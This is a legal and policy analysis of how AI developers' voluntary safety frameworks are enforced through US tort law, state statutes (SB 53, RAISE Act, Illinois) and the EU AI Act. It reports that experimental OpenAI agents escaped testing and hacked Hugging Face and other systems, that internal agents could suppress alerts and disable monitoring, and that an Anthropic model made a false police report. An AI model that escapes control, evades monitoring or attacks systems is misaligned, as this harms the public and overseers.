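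Causation may be the hardest part to prove. If a terrorist used a model to plan an attack, the developer could argue that the terrorist would have managed without it or that a stranger's crime was not its responsibility. The company's own tests could help the victims, because a company that had rated its model "High" for biological risk would struggle to call misuse unforeseeable. California also limits claims for purely financial harm. In 2019, its Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income in negligence when the leak had not damaged their property or injured anyone there. Companies that lost business after an AI-driven attack on someone else's network could fail to recover their losses for the same reason.

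No company could pay for the worst outcomes. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of the insurance industry, and such a catastrophe could also exceed the developer's assets. The threat of damages would then give the developer too little reason to prevent it.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public has a right to, such as health, safety or the use of a road. In California it must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. Public officials can ask a court to order whoever created the nuisance to end it (abatement). They do not have to prove that the company broke a promise, although its framework could help show that it knew of the danger.

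Prosecutors have extended nuisance law from polluted rivers to consumer products, with mixed results. In 2017, a California appeals court largely upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use despite knowing it was hazardous. But in 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law was not a tool for regulating products.

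### California's suit against OpenAI

The most important test so far of these older laws began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in July. AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had left the company's testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part and the attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

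Bonta brings claims under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. In the unfair competition claim, he alleges that OpenAI told customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. He says it actually removed safeguards from models during testing, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

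The allegation about internal policies is the closest the case comes to enforcing a voluntary framework. Breaking an internal rule does not deceive anyone who has never heard of it, so to prove deception Bonta needs to connect OpenAI's conduct to its public statements. He has a reasonable case if OpenAI claimed constant oversight of its tests, because a court can compare that claim with the records. Words such as "robust" are easier to defend as opinion. OpenAI could also argue that a safeguard can fail without making earlier descriptions of it false. That argument would be weaker if OpenAI's staff knew of the gaps when the company described the safeguard.

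For the nuisance claim, Bonta has to show a danger to the public that continues after the attack has ended. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also describes intrusions into foreign government databases of health information and into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the state fears interference with power grids, hospitals, emergency services and banks. The number of incidents makes the danger look less like a single accident, but a judge would still have to decide whether a risk of future hacking interferes with a public right. The nuisance claim seems to be the more novel and less certain half of the suit.

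Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and pay civil penalties. He also wants the company to give up profits from the practices he considers unsafe, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and would not give details of every incident it knew about.

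OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and built a system for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He said OpenAI had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

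Other companies have had related problems. The nonprofits' complaint lists incidents involving Anthropic's models, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that METR, the non-profit evaluator, told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. Its rivals' problems might help OpenAI show that it followed industry custom, but they can't make its own statements true. Pusateri's complaint is more persuasive as an argument for legislation, because an order against OpenAI would leave other developers free to carry on as before.

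The caption of the complaint does not cite SB 53, California's frontier AI law. The state could still be relying on it, since the word "unlawful" in the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff sue over violations of other statutes. SB 53's duty to report incidents may not have helped much anyway, because it is narrow and apparently did not cover this incident.

### The nonprofits' suits

Two private suits test whether anyone other than the state can use these laws. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology brought the first on 29 September, suing OpenAI over the same attack under California's computer crime law. As Bot Mutiny explains in *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the group relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The group must still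 show that OpenAI acted "knowingly and without permission", which will be difficult if the company did not know what its agents were doing. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

On 12 November, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, filed a much more ambitious case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Relying only on the Unfair Competition Law, the nonprofits allege that the companies are building systems they cannot understand or control, with "no realistic plan" to prevent harm, and ask the court to stop them. The nonprofits' evidence includes the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate that there is a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go very badly.

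Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property. They may be able to, because California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an association could sue after diverting staff time to respond to a practice that threatened its mission. The remedy is a bigger obstacle. Judges often decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to make complex economic policy, and an order halting frontier AI development would do that. Winning would also not make the frameworks binding, because the nonprofits' main argument is that the companies' technology is too dangerous to develop, whatever the companies have promised.

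### Late remedies and the advantage of silence

Most of these laws apply only after something has gone wrong. A negligence plaintiff must show an injury, and a shareholder must show a loss. The attorney general can act earlier and seek an injunction to prevent future harm, but only if he knows there is a problem. In the OpenAI case, the state sued four months after the attack, and by its own account still doesn't know how many incidents there were. Wildeford points out that Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a 1911 collapse killed 78 people. Lawsuits can also improve safety after disasters that are small enough to learn from, but this is a poor way to deal with the catastrophes that frameworks are supposed to prevent.

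The law can also penalise candour. A company that publishes a detailed framework gives plaintiffs specific statements to test, which a company that publishes nothing avoids. Securities law works similarly. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that a company does not violate the main antifraud rule by pure silence, but can by telling half-truths. Bonta's complaint shows that honest reporting is also risky. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and the company's later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

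A company can only partly protect itself from legal claims by promising nothing. Negligence, nuisance and the ban on unfair practices still apply to it, and its rivals' frameworks may show what it should have done. Customers and governments also ask for safety documents. A vague framework is probably more attractive than none, since a company can get credit for publishing it and replace "will" with "may" wherever a court might hold it to its word. xAI and Google DeepMind both made edits of this kind in 2025, though there is no evidence that fear of lawsuits was the reason.

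In 2004, California began requiring commercial websites that collect personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it, so they could no longer avoid commitments by not publishing a policy. SB 53 does much the same for large AI developers' safety frameworks and adds its own ban on misleading statements.

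## What do the California, New York and Illinois laws require?

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state adopted the law after its governor vetoed a much stricter bill. New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53's wording.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It would also have required yearly outside audits, reports of safety incidents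 within 72 hours, and identity checks on customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and more for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum for a first violation would have been $100 million.

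Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it would impose strict standards on even the most basic uses of large models. He then convened a group of experts led by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice.

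The group published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It drew on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies learned of dangers from their own research and withheld the findings from the public. It therefore focused mainly on getting information from AI companies. It recommended that they disclose how they test and protect their models, that the state collect incident reports, and that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who look for flaws. It took no position on any particular bill.

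Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. After the report appeared, he added requirements to publish frameworks and report incidents. According to the California Legislature, three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, including Encode, whose president was one of the Future of Life Institute's graders. California State Assembly staff called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

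SB 53 leaves out most of what made SB 1047 demanding. It has no shutdown requirement, no ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, no mandatory audits and no penalty tied to the cost of training. It also omits the working group's proposed protection for outside researchers.

SB 53 did little to meet Newsom's first objection, because it still selects models by the computing power used to train them. The legislators acknowledged this in their findings, writing that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The bill was easier to sign mainly because it required less of the companies it covered.

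### Who has to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. The threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and other later training, so a developer cannot stay under it by splitting training into stages.

Only large frontier developers need a framework. The law counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates towards the $500 million threshold, so a small laboratory inside a big company counts as large. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has nothing yet to sell does not, however capable its model. Revenue is a poor measure of which developers might cause a catastrophe, though it does show fairly well which can afford the paperwork.

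Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, and not make misleading statements or retaliate against whistleblowers. But SB 53 provides no penalty for a smaller developer that hides an incident, because its penalties apply only to large developers. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap. California's attorney general might be able to close this gap in that state by using the Unfair Competition Law.

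The definition of catastrophic risk has an exception that resembles OpenAI's fixed baseline for biological help. A developer can disregard information that its model gives out if the public can already get much the same information from "a source other than a foundation model", so a rival's chatbot doesn't count.

### The framework

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that covers ten topics. Four of these are how the developer sets and tests capability thresholds, how it applies safeguards, how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards.

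Another three topics are protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, responding to critical safety incidents, and managing the risks of the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. For the remaining three, the company must explain how it draws on outside standards and industry best practice, how it makes sure that staff carry out the framework, and when it will revise the document.

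A company has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the law sets no minimum. For example, a company must have thresholds but can set them where it likes. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the item on third parties "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". A company could arguably satisfy this item by writing that it seldom uses third parties.

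The list also omits how much risk a company would accept, which Stelling and colleagues found was what companies were weakest at defining. SB 53 requires companies to define the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, but not how much danger may remain once the safeguards are in place.

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI loosened passages of their frameworks without explaining why. Under SB 53, they would have had to publicly justify any material change. However, the law does not define "material", and companies tend to describe their own changes as minor. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it called the revision minor.

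The 30 days start when the company makes the change, so the public may not learn of a weaker rule until the company is already working under it. Nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing.

### Reports on new models

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must give basic facts: a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card that contains all the required information satisfies the requirement.

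The deadline is the most useful part of this duty. For a model above the threshold, SB 53 would now forbid xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card and Google's delay in publishing one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google might have argued that its release was exempt, since it called the release experimental and the law does not count access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" a model as deployment. But that exception suits a limited trial with selected testers much better than a release to everyone.

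SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also banned from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements is easier to enforce than the older laws on deception and securities fraud. The attorney general does not have to show that customers cared about the statement, or that anyone bought shares because of it and lost money. An overoptimistic claim about monitoring could violate SB 53 even if no customer read it.

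### Confidential reports to the state

Companies often use their most capable models in-house for months before releasing them, so a transparency report comes too late to reveal the risks of that period. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. The public has no right to see these summaries.

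Frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
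- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The requirement of death or injury excludes some serious incidents. If a foreign government stole the complete weights of the most capable model in the world, the company would not have to report the theft to California unless someone was hurt. Losing control of a model is also not enough on its own to require a report. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any reported injury, so the attack would have qualified only under the rule about deception, which has several conditions.

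Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. These summaries may be short, since few incidents meet the definition.

### Whistleblowers, penalties and who may sue

Employees are often the only people who could tell regulators about a danger. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in a report.

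An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and needs to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

Few people qualify, however, because the protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a problem while doing other work is not covered. California's general whistleblower law protects that engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53. It gives less protection to someone who sees a serious danger when no rule has been broken, and there could be many such dangers because SB 53 is so permissive.

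Apart from retaliation suits, only the attorney general can enforce SB 53. A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework.

### New York's original bill and its replacement

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finalized SB 53. This original version was closer to SB 1047. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), it applied to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. That test would have covered a rich start-up with no revenue. The bill also set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

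Its most important clause, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, forbade a large developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This was an outside standard, on the fourth rung of the ladder, so a company that released a model that posed such a risk would have broken the law even if its own framework allowed the release.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the original version would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". In March 2026, she signed a law that replaced the original article with a near copy of SB 53. The new version dropped the ban on unreasonably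 risky releases, replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

Hochul was partly right about specificity. Test results as ambiguous as those from Anthropic's biology trials would have given a judge little basis for a ruling. But courts regularly apply standards of reasonableness to new products, and some cases would have been easy. A company that rated its own model "High" for biological risk and released it without safeguards would have had little defence. The ban would probably have mattered only in flagrant cases like that one. Under the replacement, the state can punish such a release only if the company's own framework ruled it out or the company misled people about it.

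Under an early version of the bill in the New York State Senate, a company would have had to state its requirements in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether it had followed them. The final act has no such test.

### How New York now differs from California

The framework duties are nearly the same in California and New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical, but the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* differs from California's text in one phrase. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's attorney general could use those words against a framework made up of generalities, though no court has considered them.

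The bigger difference is that New York creates an office for frontier AI that can write regulations to carry out the act. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and has enforced detailed cybersecurity rules on them since 2017. The office may also consider new reporting and publication duties, such as requiring companies to send it their frameworks or more information after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has almost no comparable power. The state's Department of Technology must review each year whether the law's definitions still fit the technology, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

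New York's office cannot restore the ban that the legislature deleted, but it can ask for more information, which is a substantial power under a law that works mainly through disclosure. If the office hires people who know what to ask for, New York might get much more information than California does under the same statutory text.

New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of deciding that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. California allows 15 days. New York uses California's definition of an incident, so its law has the same gaps. In both states, the reporting period starts only once the company knows something about the incident, so a shorter deadline would not have made OpenAI notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face any sooner.

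New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement listing their offices, contacts and main owners, and pay a share of the office's costs. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change. A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, while a publicly traded one must name only those who own at least half. The office has no power to refuse a company on safety grounds, but it can fine a company $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false.

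The attorney general enforces the other duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The RAISE Act rules out private suits and has no whistleblower section, so employees must rely on the state's general labour law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois's law combines California's framework and whistleblower provisions with New York's 72-hour deadline, disclosure statement and scale of penalties, and adds a yearly independent audit. The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

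Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, only the framework and audit requirements start in January 2028. The disclosure statement is due from 1 January 2027. The duties to publish transparency reports, report incidents and protect whistleblowers have no date of their own, so they begin when the act takes effect, also on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reads the act the same way. Another firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), differs by listing transparency and incident reports alongside the framework in a sentence that begins with January 2028.

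Throughout 2027, large developers will have to give Illinois a summary of the risk assessments they conducted under their frameworks, although Illinois will not yet require them to have a framework. They will already have one because of California and New York. The delay matters more for enforcement, since Illinois cannot penalise a company for breaking its framework until 2028.

Illinois differs from the other two states in a few smaller ways. Companies must report incidents to both its emergency management agency and the attorney general. They must renew their disclosure statements every year and provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format. That format could save researchers a lot of work, since those who compile scorecards have had to compare companies by hand. Davis Wright Tremaine also counts the anonymous channel for employees as an advance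 on California, but SB 53 already requires one, including the monthly updates.

### What is new

The table sets the laws beside the voluntary practice of the leading American developers.

| Duty | Typical voluntary framework | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | From 2023 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit, 1 January 2028 |
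| Describe thresholds, safeguards and release decisions | Usual, in varying detail | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes |
| Follow the framework | Company's choice | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Explain changes | Some companies do | Within 30 days, if material | Same | Same |
| Report on each new model | Usual, sometimes late or missing | By release | By release | By release, with machine-readable summaries |
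| Send the state summaries of internal-use risks | No | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company chooses | Same, but the office must agree to another schedule | Same, but the agency must agree |
| Report critical safety incidents | No fixed deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger |
| Disclose ownership | No | No | Every two years | Every year |
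| Protect whistleblowers | Varies by company | Yes, with an anonymous channel | Only under general law | Yes, with an anonymous channel |
| Outside audit of compliance | Rare | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | None | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The first few rows mostly restate what careful companies were already doing. In its findings, California's legislature described frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers had established voluntarily, and it justified the law by saying that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. OpenAI and Anthropic could meet much of SB 53 by rearranging existing policies into a compliance document, but xAI, which had skipped a model card, had to make a real change.

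The requirement to publish a framework will not cover every company that lags behind. DeepSeek and Mistral, for example, must do so only if they exceed both the computing and revenue thresholds.

The new parts are the duty to obey the framework, the deadlines, the ban on misleading statements, the reports to the state and the protection of employees. Several of them address failures that had already happened, such as late model cards and unexplained edits. The confidential reports on internal use may be the most valuable, because no company regularly gave a state government such information before. Their value depends on the companies' candour and on whether the officials who read them understand them. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment", so a company that does few assessments will not have much to report.

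The three laws are similar enough that a company can write one framework for all of them, and Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that they amount to a national standard in practice. Their duties also apply together, so from 2028 a company that breaks one promise in its framework could face enforcement by the attorneys general of all three states, although the penalties for a first violation would total at most $3 million.

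In one respect, the three state laws require less than companies promised at the Seoul summit. The signatories agreed to stop developing a model if they could not keep its risk below their own thresholds, but none of the laws requires this. Each law requires a company to describe how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model, and then to carry out the review as described. If the company's framework permits a release even when the safeguards fall short, the laws allow it.

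## How does the European Union make frameworks binding?

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places broad duties directly on companies that offer the most capable models in the EU. A company therefore can't make a dangerous release lawful by writing a framework that permits it. None of the Act's duties mentions a safety framework by name. The provisions on frameworks are in the EU Code of Practice, which is voluntary.

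### Four duties and a voluntary code

The duties apply to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate smaller models, for instance after an alert from its panel of outside scientists, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

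Providers of these models must:

- evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- keep the models and the hardware they run on adequately secure.

A company could take "assess and reduce" to mean a week of testing or a year. To settle such questions, the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code, which it published in July 2025. Only the chapter on safety and security, one of three, concerns systemic risk.

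A company that signs the Code can show that it obeys the Act by following the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this reduces paperwork and gives the company more legal certainty. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same duties, but must show that it meets them by "alternative adequate means". The Code is still a benchmark for such a company, because the Commission's guidelines suggest that it compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. The guidelines also warn it to expect more requests for information.

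The Commission lists 21 full signatories of the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among them. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but complained that parts of the Code could slow approvals or expose trade secrets.

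xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, calling the Code's copyright provisions overreach. Its framework therefore falls under the same rules as OpenAI's. Yet xAI published its final framework, which was weaker than its draft, the month after it announced that it would sign. The Commission could not yet enforce anything at that point.

### What the framework must contain

The safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, begins with the framework. A signatory must describe how it assesses and reduces systemic risks, when during development it will run quick tests, who in the company is responsible for what, and how it will revise the document. It must also say which safeguards it would need at each level of danger, estimate when its models will reach the next level, and say whether governments or other outsiders influence its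 decisions to go ahead.

The framework must be "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. This standard rises as the field improves, so a framework that was good enough in 2025 may not be in 2027. California's law sets no such standard.

At least once a year, a signatory to the Code must assess whether its framework is still adequate and whether it has followed the framework, recording any breaches and why they happened. It must also log what changed in each new version and why. Google DeepMind's unexplained edits of September 2025 would not meet that requirement, even if the company considered them immaterial, because the Code requires a log for "any update".

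### Deciding that a risk is acceptable

The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other risks, using a list of examples that includes threats to privacy, democracy and mental health.

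For each of the four risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's biology thresholds have this form, since the company treats GPT-6 Astra as High but not Critical. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for hacking, so the company needs one in the separate framework it keeps for regulators.

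The signatory must then justify why staying within its criteria would keep the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary withhold or recall the model. Companies made a similar promise in Seoul.

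The company still chooses how much risk to accept. A signatory can amend its framework, but it has to send the new version to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and explain the change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that defining the limit in advance stops companies from adjusting it just before a release, but this is only partly true because signatories can amend their frameworks.

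The Code also fits poorly with the argument that a company may accept more risk because its rivals already have. A signatory must show that the risk from its own model is acceptable, and a competitor's recklessness doesn't obviously help it do so. The Code does make one allowance of this kind, in that a company need not protect a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one.

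### When outsiders must test the model

Before releasing a model, signatories to the Code must bring in qualified outside evaluators, in addition to their own staff, to test it for each systemic risk. The evaluators must not depend financially on the company. They should get enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most tests.

A company can go without an outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when its model is no more dangerous than an earlier model that has already passed a full assessment. The second is when it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It may then go ahead, but it must count the missing test as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company might be tempted to search half-heartedly, although it must justify to the AI Office why it has no evaluator.

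After releasing a model, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not sue or otherwise retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. SB 53 gives evaluators no such protection.

### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

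| | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Unredacted, within five business days of approval | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Report on each model | By release, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise | A summary of results and safeguards, on the same condition |
| Serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days | No duty to publish |

The confidential report on a model must contain much more than a system card. It must explain in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It must also include all relevant test results and, from each test, at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so officials can check the company's interpretation of the scores. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to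 15 business days late, provided it sends its main reasoning on time. Companies must generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

Companies have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day rule covers stolen model weights and cyberattacks, and unlike California's rules on theft and loss of control, it applies even if no one is hurt. As in the American states, the reporting period starts only when the company learns that its model was involved.

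The public sees less of a developer's framework under the Code than under California law, which requires large developers to publish the framework itself, with redactions. The Code calls for only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary".

### A regulator that can reject a framework

Suppose a company's framework sets its first biological threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it for years. The Commission could ask the company to justify the threshold, run its own tests on the model, and conclude that the company had not assessed or reduced the risk as the Act requires. California's attorney general could not punish the company for setting the threshold that high.

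The Commission can then order the company to correct the problem. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, an implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 sets out how the Commission can bring in independent experts to evaluate a model and how a company can respond to the case against it.

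This power has limits. The Commission doesn't approve frameworks before a release, so a company can put a model on the market first and argue with the Commission afterwards. Neither the Act nor the Code specifies how likely a catastrophe must be before the risk is unacceptable. The Commission would have a strong argument in a clear case like the one above, but when test results are ambiguous, it would have to persuade a court that its judgement was better than the company's.

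### Objections

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the Act's main obligations because they thought the rules too burdensome. The Code requires a lot of work, especially the outside testing and the detailed reports, but leading developers already do much of it. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a draft of the safety chapter with companies' own documents and found similar practices at five or more companies for most of the chapter's measures. The Code also lets smaller firms give less detail in their reports.

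The burden will be harder to defend if the Act's reach keeps growing. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the text, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or find a better test. Many of those models would be far from the frontier, and regulating them would take officials' time and companies' money.

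Critics also object that "systemic risk" is too vague to comply with. This is much less of a problem for the four named risks, since each is defined and companies know they must address them. But for the longer list, a company has to decide for itself whether, say, its model's effect on mental health counts as systemic, and the Commission might disagree.

Other critics think companies had too much influence over the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, complained in 2025 that AI developers had special workshops with the drafters. Some of the text loosened between drafts. The first draft, as The Decoder reported, promised "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", without the final version's exception for companies that can't find an evaluator. According to LexisNexis, the third draft dropped performance indicators and gave companies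 more freedom in how to meet the Code's aims.

These changes favoured companies, but that doesn't prove lobbying caused them. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and a rule that nobody could follow would have been a bad one. The drafters also kept outside evaluation in the Code even though companies fought it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over these providers on 2 August 2026, as planned. The EU had agreed to postpone only the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring. Those rules will apply from December 2027 or later, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

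On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office has also opened a whistleblower channel, as the Code's drafters had recommended.

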